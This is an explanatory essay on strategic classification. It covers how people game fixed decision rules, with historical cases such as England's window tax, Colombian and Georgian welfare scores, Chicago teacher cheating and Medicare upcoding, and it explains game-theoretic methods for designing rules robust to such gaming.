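# Strategic gaming of algorithmic decisions by the people they assess

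## What does it mean to game a decision rule?

Gaming a decision rule means changing the facts the rule uses, to get a better decision, without changing the quality the rule's makers want to detect. People game credit scores, search rankings, spam filters and school admissions. Computer scientists study this under the name strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts people or things into classes, such as "admit" and "reject", and the field concerns classifiers whose subjects change their features in response.

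*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in their parents' home. A school that selects pupils with a statistical model might therefore benefit from including that number. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learn that the number matters can buy many that nobody will read. This makes the child's application look stronger without making the child a better student.

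The school's model is a decision rule, a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person or item into a decision. Either a computer or a clerk can carry out the procedure. The number of books is a feature, one of the facts that the rule takes as input. If the school combines all the features into a score and admits every child who scores 70 or more, then 70 is the threshold, the score at which the decision changes.

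The manipulation cost is the money, effort or risk it takes a person to change a feature by a given amount. For a family that goes from 50 books to 100, Hardt and colleagues take it to be just the price of the extra books. A family slightly below the threshold will probably buy them. A family far below it may not be able to afford enough books, and one already above it has no reason to buy any. Each family's best response is the change, possibly none, that leaves it best off given the rule and the manipulation cost. Hardt and colleagues base a formal game between school and parents on this choice.

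### Why a good predictor stops predicting

The original statistic may have been accurate. Families in the old data bought books for their own reasons, and those reasons were related to how their children did at school. Once a school place depends on the number of books at home, some families own books because of the rule, so two quite different households can have the same count.

In an invented example, 40 of a school's 100 applicants come from homes with at least 100 books, and 32 of those 40 (80 percent) would do well at the school. Of the other 60, 24 (40 percent) would do well. Now 30 of the 60 families buy enough books to reach 100, and 12 of their children would do well, the same share as before. The group with at least 100 books has grown to 70, of whom 44 (63 percent) would do well, although no child has changed. If all 60 families buy enough books, every applicant passes a test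 for 100 books, and the school can't use it to tell them apart.

Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets, and each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog, he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The oil shock and a property boom and bust had also disturbed the figures. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases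 to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which is about the auditing of British universities.

Two related ideas date from the same decade. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more heavily social decisions rely on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt it and distort the process it monitors. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, holds that people change their economic behaviour in response to policy, so a model fitted under one policy can mispredict the effects of another.

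Strathern's wording is too strong if taken literally. Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, derive what they call a qualified version of the law for lending. Their lender fits a model on past borrowers who had no reason to manipulate their data, then applies it to new borrowers who know the model. A borrower whose true feature is x repays with probability F(a + bx), where a is a baseline, b measures how strongly the feature bears on repayment, and F converts the sum into a probability. In the simplest case, a new borrower can show the lender x + δ instead of x, at a cost that varies from person to person. If b is zero, the feature never helped predict repayment, so manipulation cannot make it less predictive. If b is above zero and the lender keeps the old model, its coefficients no longer fit. When the lender estimates them again on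 the new borrowers, a, b or both are lower.

How much the lender loses depends on who manipulates. If every borrower adds the same δ, the lender can subtract it. A borrower who shows a value z then has a true value of z − δ and repays with probability F((a − bδ) + bz). The slope is unchanged, the baseline is lower, and the model predicts as well as if manipulation were impossible. (Likewise, if every family had bought exactly fifty books, the school could have subtracted fifty from each count, and only the families would have lost money.) The lender's predictions get worse when only some borrowers add δ, because the same z may then belong to a stronger borrower who did not manipulate or a weaker one who did. Weaker borrowers also have more reason to manipulate, since a given rise in score cuts the interest rate more when the score is low.

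This result is mathematical, so we can't infer from it how many borrowers actually behave this way. Practitioners do worry about it, though. Gamba and Hennessy quote Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, who suspects that people work so hard on their scores that they are "mucking with their relationship to the underlying credit risk".

### Gaming, improvement, lying and breaking in

Suppose a lender's rule counts the balance on an applicant's credit card. An applicant who moves the debt elsewhere for the week in which the lender looks, then moves it back, is gaming the rule, because this lowers the balance without changing their ability to repay. Paying the debt off for good with extra earnings also lowers the balance, but it is improvement because it makes the applicant a safer borrower. An applicant who earned 40,000 last year but writes 60,000 on the form is lying about a feature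 rather than changing it. Someone who gets into the lender's computer and overwrites the score bypasses the rule.

Gaming is hardest to distinguish from improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) separates the two by their causal effects. Changing a feature is gaming if it would change only the prediction, and improvement if it would also change the person's true quality.

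Their example is a software company that counts applicants' contributions to open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. If skilled programmers contribute more only because they are already skilled, and contributing teaches them nothing, then an applicant who piles up contributions is gaming, but if contributing is how people become skilled, the same applicant is improving. Both explanations would produce the same correlation in the company's old records, so the company can't tell from the correlation alone which is true. Intuition is not much help either. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality may not raise productivity, though it sounds as if it should.

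Lending has the same grey areas. An applicant who pays off a credit card with money from a sister has improved if the money was a gift, but has mostly just moved the debt if it was a loan. Leaving that loan off a form that asks for all debts is also a lie. In another case, a borrower falsely disputes a late payment that really happened, and the credit bureau, the firm that keeps the file, deletes the entry. The borrower has lied through an official process, and the file ends up the same as if someone had broken into the bureau's system and deleted the entry.

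Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" to gain an advantage that nobody intended. Mathematical models often don't separate such methods from dishonest ones. In Gamba and Hennessy's model, the lender sees a number higher than the true one, and the same equations apply whether the borrower moved a debt elsewhere for a week or forged a payslip. In practice, the two borrowers differ mostly in the risk they take, which a model can include in the manipulation cost.

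The word "gaming" also implies blame, usually by the system's operator. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Burrell and others, who argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them, whether or not their action counts as gaming. I would therefore not read the term as a judgment of the person.

The distinction is older than the current literature. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) draw an equivalent one without the causal vocabulary, and Miller and colleagues find similar considerations in statistical work on lending from 1997.

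### What makes a rule exploitable

How much people can gain by gaming a rule depends on whether they know the rule, whether it stays fixed, whether the features it uses are easy to change, and whether anyone checks for cheating and punishes it.

Parents who do not know that the school counts books will not buy any for that reason. A rule is transparent if its owner discloses how it works to the people it assesses, and opaque otherwise. Opaque rules do not always stay unknown. Hardt and colleagues point out that details leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. In some fields, the owner has little choice about transparency. Gamba and Hennessy quote the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac as saying that where regulators scrutinise scoring models, the effect of each variable must be traceable and explainable.

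Knowing the rule is not enough to game it, however. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can game algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They ask how closely the features an algorithm uses track the factors that should decide the case, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. *Algorithmic opacity as a principal-agent problem* argues that decision-makers who want secrecy for their own benefit can cite the risk of gaming as an excuse.

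Whether a rule stays fixed matters because gaming it takes an investment up front. If the school counts books every year, families can copy what worked for their neighbours and reuse the books in the attic for younger children, but if it drops the count next spring, the money they spent is wasted. Many owners of statistical rules change them by retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer data. Retraining can correct for past gaming, but people then respond to the new model, so the correction may not last.

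*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a rule that multiplies each feature by a weight β and adds up the results. Changing a feature by m costs the person cm²/2, where c reflects how hard the feature is to change, so large changes cost disproportionately more. The person gains βm from the change, and the gain minus the cost is greatest at m = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. Doubling the weight on a feature therefore doubles the manipulation and quadruples the inflation of the score, while doubling c halves both. Other things equal, people have most reason to distort the features that the model weights most heavily. The formula applies to a smooth score; a threshold changes the incentives because a score just below it earns nothing.

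Checks and penalties add to the expected cost of cheating. Suppose a loan is worth 1,000 to an applicant and a forged payslip costs 50. If the lender catches one forger in ten and being caught costs the forger 20,000, the expected penalty is 2,000, which is more than the loan is worth. If the lender never checks, the penalty has no effect. Checks and penalties apply more to lying than to gaming in the narrow sense. When parents buy books to game a rule and keep them in the attic, nobody inspects the attic, and an inspection would only find books the parents were free to buy.

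A rule can be vulnerable in some of these respects and still be hard to game. The age at which a state pension begins is public and seldom changes, but nobody can change their date of birth, and the state keeps its own record of it.

Did AI make decision rules exploitable, or has this long been true of any fixed, knowable rule, whether it is a clerk's checklist or a trained model? The answer depends on which of the four properties machine learning has changed, and on what people did to credit scores, search engines, spam filters and fraud checks before and after it came into use.

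## Were fixed rules gamed before machine learning?

People gamed fixed rules long before machine learning. Most of the evidence comes from economists who found patterns in tax rolls, welfare files and exam answers that honest behaviour could hardly produce. Some of the cases are recent, but none used a machine-learning model to make the decision. Officials counted windows or exam marks, or added up points from a fixed table.

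### The window tax

In 1696 King William III introduced a tax on English houses based on their number of windows. The government wanted richer households to pay more and took windows as a sign of wealth. Collectors could count windows from the street, whereas an older tax on hearths had required them to go inside people's homes, which people resented. But windows were a rough measure of wealth from the start. Adam Smith pointed out that a country house renting for ten pounds might have more windows than a London house renting for five hundred.

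*The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) uses local tax records to see how households responded to the tax. Between 1747 and 1757, households with nine windows or fewer paid no window tax. Those with ten to fourteen paid sixpence for every window, including the first nine, so the tenth window cost them 60 pence (five shillings), when the average income was a little under twenty pounds a year. The rate per window rose again at 15 windows and at 20. An Act of Parliament set these thresholds, so any householder could find out what they were.

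The sample has 496 houses, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. In the whole sample, 18.8 percent of houses had nine windows, while 4.2 percent had eight and 4.2 percent had ten. At the next threshold, 17.7 percent had 14 windows and only 1.6 percent had 15. At the last, 6.5 percent had 19 and 1.0 percent had 20. In an earlier version of the paper, Schwab and Oates (2014) found that if neighbouring counts were equally common, chance would produce spikes this large less than once in a thousand samples.

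Economists call this clustering "bunching" and use it to detect responses to a rule. Households differ in size, money and taste, so without the tax the number of houses should change gradually from one window count to the next. The tax gives a reason for nine windows to be more than four times as common as eight or ten, and it is hard to think of an architectural one. A family that would have liked ten or eleven windows does better to stop at nine, while a family that wants twenty-five will probably pay. This produces a spike just below the threshold and a shortage just above it. To measure the spike, researchers must estimate what the distribution would have been without the threshold, using neighbouring values, a period with a different rule, or people who had nothing to gain from staying below it.

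In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows, which allows a second test. If the tax had caused the clustering, the spike should have moved to seven windows. Of 170 houses in records from 1761 to 1765, 27.4 percent had seven windows, compared with 3.0 percent in the earlier sample. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire rather than Ludlow, so some of the difference may be local, but local taste would not explain a spike directly below the new threshold.

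Clustering does not show how people got below the threshold. Many families bricked up windows or built houses with fewer of them, which is gaming because their homes were darker but they were just as rich as before. Others boarded up windows until the collector had gone, bribed the assessor, or put a few sacks of grain in a living room to pass it off as exempt, which is closer to lying. In 1747 Parliament began fining households 20 shillings for each blocked window they reopened without notice, and Oates and Schwab think the records after that date are fairly close to the real number of windows.

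Oates and Schwab mention French army records with too few men slightly above 1.57 metres, the minimum height for conscription, and too many below it. Men cannot make themselves two centimetres shorter, so the clustering suggests false measurements.

The method also misses gaming away from a threshold. A family that went from 30 windows to 25 saved money but didn't add to any spike. To estimate the total response, Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households and tuned the model to match the real figures. In the simulation, the tax reduced the average number of windows per house from 16.2 to 14.1 and led almost 30 percent of households to move to a threshold. These estimates are rough. For instance, none of the simulated households chose ten windows, although about 21 of the real ones had them.

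### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia's government began to direct more of its social spending to the poor. To identify them, it created a poverty score called SISBEN, from the Spanish for "System of Beneficiary Selection", which ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that when local officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared in the scores exactly at the threshold for benefits. Most of the detail below comes from the working version, Camacho and Conover (2010).

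Interviewers took a questionnaire door to door in the poorer neighbourhoods, and a computer program turned the answers into points for education, housing, utilities and the make-up of the household. In the full points table, which Camacho and Conover reprint in an appendix, a dirt floor earned 0 points and a cement floor 3.6967. A family got 0 points for schooling if its highest earner had none, and 7.3434 if that person had finished secondary school. An urban family with a total of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, in later years, for help with housing, food and education. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality decided when to hold its interviews and processed the answers itself.

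Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation, which it also handed out as a pamphlet. The threshold was 47 both before and after this. Camacho and Conover had the answers and scores of about 18 million people in urban areas, from interviews between 1994 and 2003, so they could compare the years before and after the formula's release.

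For each year, they estimated how far the number of people dropped between scores just below the threshold and scores just above it. From 1994 to 1997, the estimates were between 0.02 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The drop rose to 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001, and was still 1.55 in 2003.

Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for this break, and none accounted for it. They worked through the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula itself produced no jump at 47. Colombia's 1999 recession could have made more families poor, but that would have shifted the whole distribution rather than created a sharp drop at one score. They also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody's benefits depended on the answers, and found no break at 47. The interviewers had not moved on to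 poorer neighbourhoods over time, either.

The effect of releasing the formula is harder to separate from the effects of other things people learned in the same years. At first, many Colombians thought they only had to be interviewed to qualify. They gradually realised that they also needed a low score, which would have increased the demand for low scores even without the pamphlet. Every municipality could get the formula at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without it. Still, people could use the formula to work out which answers add up to 46, which they could not have done just by wanting a lower score.

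#### Officials and households

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and found that most of them matched, so in most places the manipulation must have been done by changing the answers, not by overwriting a family's final score. They then looked for families in the same municipality and month with the same points on all four parts of the questionnaire, and flagged the places and months where this was unusually common. They identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 national survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997.

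In one municipality, the records show interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Every record names the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. This looks like the work of someone in the municipal office, since households copying from their neighbours could not have produced it.

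An intermediary games a rule on another person's behalf or supplies its inputs, and these officials did both. Much of this was lying about features rather than changing them. Households also took part. Camacho and Conover report stories of families who moved or hid their belongings, or borrowed children for the interview, and they do not rule out that individual cheating was widespread. But interviewers could see the floor and walls, and families had to show identity cards and birth certificates, which made some of these lies harder.

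#### Elections

Mayors had a reason to hand out low scores, because a family that got health insurance might vote for the mayor's party. Colombian mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help an ally or run for another post later. Before the formula's release, when people thought an interview was enough, the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most visibly in 1997. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. After 1998 there were no obvious election spikes in interviews, and the break at 47 appeared instead. They argue that the formula made it easier to win votes by altering scores.

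If so, there should be more cheating where an extra vote is worth more. Camacho and Conover compared the closeness of each municipality's previous mayoral election with the scores from the six months before the next one. Where the previous race had been closer by one standard deviation (a winning margin about 18 percentage points smaller), the break at 47 was 0.18 of a standard deviation larger. They found no such relation in interviews from earlier in the election year or from the year before, when there was less to gain. The main result rests on only 132 observations, so its exact size is uncertain. The break was also slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations and newspaper readers, where officials presumably ran a greater risk of exposure.

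Camacho and Conover estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that about three million scores were altered in a country of roughly 40 million people. That is about a third of the number of people who should have qualified according to the household surveys. In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire and a formula that it kept secret.

### Georgia's social assistance score

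Georgia, in the Caucasus, has used a similar score since 2015, but there the households gamed it. A national agency interviews families about their income, spending, possessions and living conditions, and the resulting score sets a monthly cash benefit. Under the 2019 rates, the payment per household member fell by 10 lari at scores of 30,000, 57,000 and 60,000, and from 30 lari to nothing at 65,000. A family of four just above 65,000 therefore received 120 lari (about 40 dollars) a month less than one just below it. The families studied in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) had an average income of 288 lari.

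Families who thought their score was wrong could ask for another interview after a year. McConnell and Millán-Quijano compared each household's first score with its last. The distribution of first scores was smooth at 57,000, 60,000 and 65,000. The last scores clustered just below 65,000 but showed no break at the other two. About 10 percent of households slightly below 65,000 had asked for a new interview, compared with about 30 percent of those slightly above it. Interviews that the agency itself had started, for reasons such as a birth or a new job, showed no such jump, which makes it unlikely that officials caused the clustering.

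To find out what the households had changed, McConnell and Millán-Quijano compared families who had asked for a second interview with families whom the agency had chosen to visit again. Those who had asked were much more likely to report fewer rural possessions, especially livestock, but not less land or fewer buildings. A family can sell a cow or leave it with a relative before the interview, but a field is much harder to sell quickly or hide. McConnell and Millán-Quijano did not know how much weight the formula gave to each answer, and the families may not have known either. The families probably only needed to know their own score and guess that owning fewer animals would lower it.

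Some of the families may also have been correcting real mistakes. A household slightly above 65,000 has more to gain from a correction than one slightly below, so honest families would also ask more often there. McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat the request as a sign of manipulation, which is probably too strict. The fall in reported livestock suggests that many families prepared for the visit, although they could have sold animals rather than hidden them. The agency stopped payments for at least a year if it judged that a family had given unreliable information, and a little under half of the requests led to a higher benefit without this penalty.

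The Georgian records also allow a check on the clustering method, because they show who asked for a new interview and what happened next. McConnell and Millán-Quijano used them to estimate directly that about 12 percent of households just above the threshold got below it by requesting one. Two standard methods that use only the shape of the distribution gave 11 and 13 percent. The extra benefits and interviews cost the government about 109,000 lari a month, a quarter of what it had originally paid to households with first scores between 65,000 and 70,000.

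Colombia and Georgia used similar rules, but different people controlled the inputs. Colombian mayors had the questionnaires in their own offices and wanted to win votes. In Georgia, a national agency held the records, but families could ask for another visit and decide what the interviewer would find.

### Chicago's school tests

Teachers can be intermediaries too. In 1996, new leaders of the Chicago public schools gave much more weight to a standardised multiple-choice test, particularly for low-achieving pupils. Teachers knew this, and some handled the answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in the answers of every pupil in grades 3 to 8 who took the test between 1993 and 2000.

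Jacob and Levitt combined two kinds of evidence to detect teachers who corrected their pupils' answers, rather than looking for clustering at a pass mark. One was an unusual rise in a class's scores followed by a fall. If a teacher corrects the answers, the class does surprisingly well that year, but the pupils have learned nothing extra, so they do surprisingly badly the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked the classes by how much their scores had risen and computed g² + (1 − h)², where g is a class's rank this year, from 0 to 1, and h is the rank of the same pupils next year. A class in the middle both times gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A class that falls from 0.95 to 0.10 gets about 1.7.

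The other evidence was in the answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in identical answers to the same run of questions for many pupils. The pupils may also get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either kind of evidence can appear without cheating, since a good teacher may raise scores and a class that has practised one topic may answer alike. In classes that were probably honest, the two were only weakly related. But extreme cases of both occurred together far more often than chance would explain, and Jacob and Levitt used this to estimate how many classes had cheated.

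They estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method missed many moderate cases when they tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves. It also cannot detect a teacher who gives the class extra time. After 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the others, which fits the change in incentives.

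The schools then let Jacob and Levitt test the method. In spring 2002, they report in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, more than 100 classes retook the test under controlled conditions. Scores fell steeply in the classes that the method had marked as likely cheaters, while other classes with large gains and classes picked at random kept their gains. This is stronger evidence than a suspicious pattern alone, because Jacob and Levitt had named the suspects before they saw the new results.

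### Diagnosis codes in Medicare

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers more for members who are likely to cost more, because otherwise insurers would have a reason to avoid the sick. The payment for each member is a base amount, about 10,000 dollars a year in 2014, multiplied by a risk score. The score is the sum of fixed weights for age, sex and diagnosed conditions, and insurers know how much each diagnosis adds to the payment. Diabetes with acute complications, for example, added about 3,400 dollars a year. The regulator estimates the weights by regression on past spending, so this rule is the closest of the five to a trained model, although a clerk with a table of the weights could apply it by hand.

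Doctors report diagnoses to insurers, who pass them on, so insurers influence the features that determine their own payments. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, describe behaviour ranging from extra check-ups that patients value to outright fraud. An insurer can also pay doctors according to the diagnosis codes they record. Every extra condition raises the insurer's payment, so there is no threshold for scores to cluster around.

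Geruso and Layton compared whole counties, because sicker people might prefer private plans, which would skew a direct comparison of private and public patients. If people only move between the two kinds of insurance, the average health of the county stays the same, and so should its average score. If private insurers report more conditions for the same people, the county's average rises as more people join them. From 2006 private enrolment grew quickly, but unevenly across counties. Where the private share grew by 10 percentage points, the county's average risk score rose by 0.64 percent, which implies that a person's score was about 6.4 percent higher in a private plan in the first year. For a real change in health to have the same effect, 39 percent of the people in a market would have to become diabetic.

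The gap grew to 8.7 percent in the second year of membership, and it was about 16 percent in plans that doctors or hospitals owned. Geruso and Layton also followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and joined Medicare. The difference between those who would choose private plans and those who would choose public ones was stable until they joined, then jumped.

A higher score doesn't prove that any given diagnosis was false. The public programme pays most doctors the same whatever they diagnose, so they may leave real conditions unrecorded, and part of the gap could come from private insurers recording such conditions. The government pays more either way. Geruso and Layton estimate that, without a correction, the extra payments would be about 10.2 billion dollars a year, or 650 dollars per private member.

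Since 2010 the regulator has cut all private plans' risk scores by the same percentage, which was 3.41 at first and 5.91 by 2018. That would be enough if every insurer inflated its scores equally, just as Gamba and Hennessy's lender could subtract a manipulation that all borrowers shared. But suppose two plans have equally healthy members with a true score of 1.00, and one reports 1.06 while the other reports 1.16. After a cut of 5.91 percent, the first plan's score is about 1.00 and the second's is about 1.09. If the base payment is 10,000 dollars per member, the second plan is still overpaid by about 900 dollars per member.

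### How common is gaming?

These rules were all exploitable without AI. But we can't estimate from these cases how often people game fixed rules, because we included them only because someone found gaming. Economists tend to examine records where people have a lot to gain or where something already looks odd, and they seldom publish a paper just to report a smooth distribution at a threshold. Averaging the results wouldn't be useful either, because one is a share of houses with nine windows, another is a share of classes with altered answers, and another is a percentage increase in a risk score. To estimate a general rate, researchers would have to sample rules before they knew which ones people had gamed.

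The null results within these studies are more informative, since nobody selected them for a positive result. Colombia's threshold existed for four years without a detectable break. In Georgia, the same families, with the same right to another interview, did not visibly cluster at thresholds where each member stood to lose only 10 lari a month. A fixed rule can therefore be open to gaming for years while few people bother, or know how. Researchers will also have missed some gaming, especially where there was no threshold to cluster at and no second set of records to compare.

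## How should a rule be set when people will adapt to it?

Medicare's regulator cuts every private plan's risk scores by the same percentage because it expects insurers to inflate them. In strategic classification, researchers treat this kind of allowance as a mathematical problem of finding the published rule that will be most accurate after people have responded to it. Such a rule is called strategy-robust. In simple cases, researchers can calculate it exactly if they know how much people can and will do to get a better result.

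### The rule comes first

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between a decision-maker, whom they call Jury, and a person, whom they call Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. A person with true features x then shows the features y that maximize f(y) − c(x, y), where c(x, y) is the cost of showing y instead of x. Acceptance raises f by 2, so a person whom the rule would reject at x moves to the lowest-cost accepted y if that cost is below 2, and otherwise stays at x.

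Jury applies f to y, but the decision is correct only if it matches the person's true class, which depends on the original x. So the school is right to admit a child whose parents bought unread books only if admitting the child would have been right without the books. The strategic maximum, as Hardt and colleagues call it, is the highest accuracy any rule can reach under these conditions, and it may be well below 100 percent.

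Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player commits to a move, and the other sees it before responding. Because Jury moves first, people can study its rule, but Jury can also plan for their responses. For each rule it might publish, Jury can work out how people would respond and how many of them it would then misclassify, and choose the rule with the fewest errors. A decision-maker who fits the best rule to old data in effect assumes that nobody will respond.

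Game models of spam filtering go back at least to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argued that the filter should move first in these models. Preparing instead for a sender who wants to do as much damage as possible makes the filter too cautious, because spammers want to make money, not to harm the email provider. Another alternative is to assume that both sides choose at the same time and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own. The provider can rely on this only if exactly one equilibrium exists, the spammer plays it too, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter beforehand. The last condition often fails because spammers can send test messages through a filter.

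### A threshold of 60 or 75

Suppose the quality of a college's applicants is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and those at 60 or above are qualified. The college sees a score that equals an applicant's quality unless the applicant games it. Each added point takes the same effort for everyone, and applicants are willing to add at most 15 points to get a place.

If the college sets the threshold at 60, every applicant between 45 and 60 raises their score to 60 and gets in. None of them is qualified, so the college misclassifies 15 percent of all applicants. If it sets the threshold at 75, applicants between 60 and 75 raise their scores to 75 and nobody below 60 can reach it, so the college admits exactly the qualified applicants.

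With the higher threshold, fifteen percent of applicants still show a false score, but now they are people who deserved a place anyway and have to game the rule to get it. Researchers call the cost to these applicants social burden. The correction works because everyone can raise their score by up to the same amount, just as a lender can subtract a manipulation that all its borrowers share.

Now suppose half the applicants can raise their scores by only 5 points and the other half by 25, whatever their quality. The average is still 15. With a threshold of 75, the college admits everyone above 70 from the first half and everyone above 50 from the other, so it rejects some applicants it should admit and admits some it should reject.

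| Threshold | Unqualified but admitted | Qualified but rejected | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| 65 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 75 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 85 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Every threshold from 65 to 85 misclassifies 10 percent of applicants, and no other threshold does better. The college can only choose between admitting unqualified applicants who are good at gaming and rejecting qualified ones who are bad at it. If it could tell the two groups apart, it could remove the error with separate thresholds of 65 and 85, but then people would have a reason to pose as members of the group with the lower threshold.

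### When is the best rule easy to find?

Real rules use many features, and Jury cannot try every possible rule. Hardt and colleagues show that the search becomes simple if the cost is separable, meaning it has the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. In the easiest case, as with the school's books, every set of features has its own cost, and switching costs the difference between the two sets, or nothing if the new set costs less.

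With such a cost, everyone who games a rule aims for the accepted set of features with the lowest cost. Whether the rule also accepts higher-cost sets doesn't affect who gets in. Jury can therefore replace even a complicated rule with one that accepts everything above a certain cost, and only has to find the right threshold.

The algorithm does this with a sample of people whose true class Jury knows. For each person, it takes one possible threshold, roughly the highest that this person would still find worth reaching. It then counts how many people in the sample Jury would misclassify at each threshold after everyone had responded, and returns the threshold with the fewest errors. In the college's case, with equal costs for everyone, it would find a threshold close to 75.

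Hardt and colleagues prove that, with a large enough sample, this rule will with high probability come as close as Jury likes to the strategic maximum. By their formula, Jury would need about 400,000 examples to be 95 percent sure of coming within ten percentage points, though far fewer would probably do in practice. The algorithm is fast even when the true classifier is too complicated for any fast method to learn from ordinary data, because gaming removes the fine distinctions that made it complicated.

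But a rule that comes close to the strategic maximum can still be poor. Under a separable cost, Jury can only sort people by how much their original features would cost to acquire, and if that has little to do with their quality, the maximum itself will be low.

Costs are often more complicated. People may have several methods to choose from, each with its own separable cost, and use whichever has the lowest. Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to this case, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of methods. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard for general costs, so a fast algorithm that always solved it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

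The proof turns a logic puzzle into a classification problem. Accepting a set of features lets in everyone who can reach it, deserving or not. In the proof, each set that might be worth accepting lets in one deserving group and two undeserving ones. Jury gains only if it picks sets that share the same few undeserving groups, and finding such a combination amounts to solving the puzzle. The result concerns the worst case and rules that come extremely close to the best one. The shortfall it allows shrinks as the population grows, so it doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, one percentage point of the best rule.

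Differences between people can also make a good rule harder to learn from examples. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, let each person have a different stake in the decision, which can be negative. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, some people without paid leave preferred not to qualify for a test, because a positive result could mean losing their income. For rules that add up weighted features, different stakes alone make learning only a little harder. But if how hard the same change is can vary arbitrarily from person to person, no finite number of examples can guarantee a nearly optimal rule, even with two features.

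### Tests on spam

Brückner and Scheffer tested their approach on four collections of real email, spanning three months to seven years. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages, half of them spam, then tested it on later messages in date order. They repeated this 20 times and compared the filters at different dates. Their best filter significantly outperformed a support vector machine, a standard method that ignores adaptation, in 69 comparisons and did significantly worse in 6. Allowing for adaptation hardly helped on the three-month collection, where the spam had little time to change.

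The same filter beat one based on simultaneous moves only 16 times and lost to it 14 times. Expecting the spam to change seems to have mattered more than getting the order of moves right. However, the spammers were not responding to these particular filters, and some of the change in email over several years must have had other causes.

Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site that recommends places. Half of the reviews were spam. The researchers chose 15 of the 60 available features and set by hand the cost of changing each one, based on how much revenue a spammer would lose. Removing a web address is expensive because the spam may then serve no purpose, whereas changing the number of words is cheap. The researchers describe the exact values as "rather arbitrary".

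Hardt and colleagues used real tips but simulated the gaming, calculating how each tip would change in response to a given rule and varying how much gaming they allowed. They also gave their algorithm a different cost function from the one they used to calculate the responses. When there was even a small amount of gaming, it was still more accurate than a support vector machine. This suggests that the cost function needn't be exactly right, at least for the kinds of error they simulated. Blending the two algorithms often gave a good compromise between accuracy and resistance to gaming. The experiment doesn't show whether real spammers would behave like the simulated ones.

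### Learning from repeated encounters

In both of these models, the decision-maker knows people's original features and what it costs to change them. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) assumes the decision-maker knows neither. People arrive one at a time, and their costs can differ. The decision-maker publishes a rule, sees only the features the next person chooses to show, then learns that person's true class and adjusts the rule.

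Dong and colleagues measure success by Stackelberg regret, the difference between the loss from the rules the decision-maker actually used and the loss from the best single rule in hindsight. The comparison allows for how people would have responded to that other rule. Suppose loss is the number of errors, and a college applies a threshold of 60 to 1,000 applicants who can all raise their scores by 15 points. The college would make about 150 errors. A threshold of 75 would have led to none, so its regret is about 150. The college could not calculate this from the recorded scores alone, because they show only how applicants responded to a threshold of 60.

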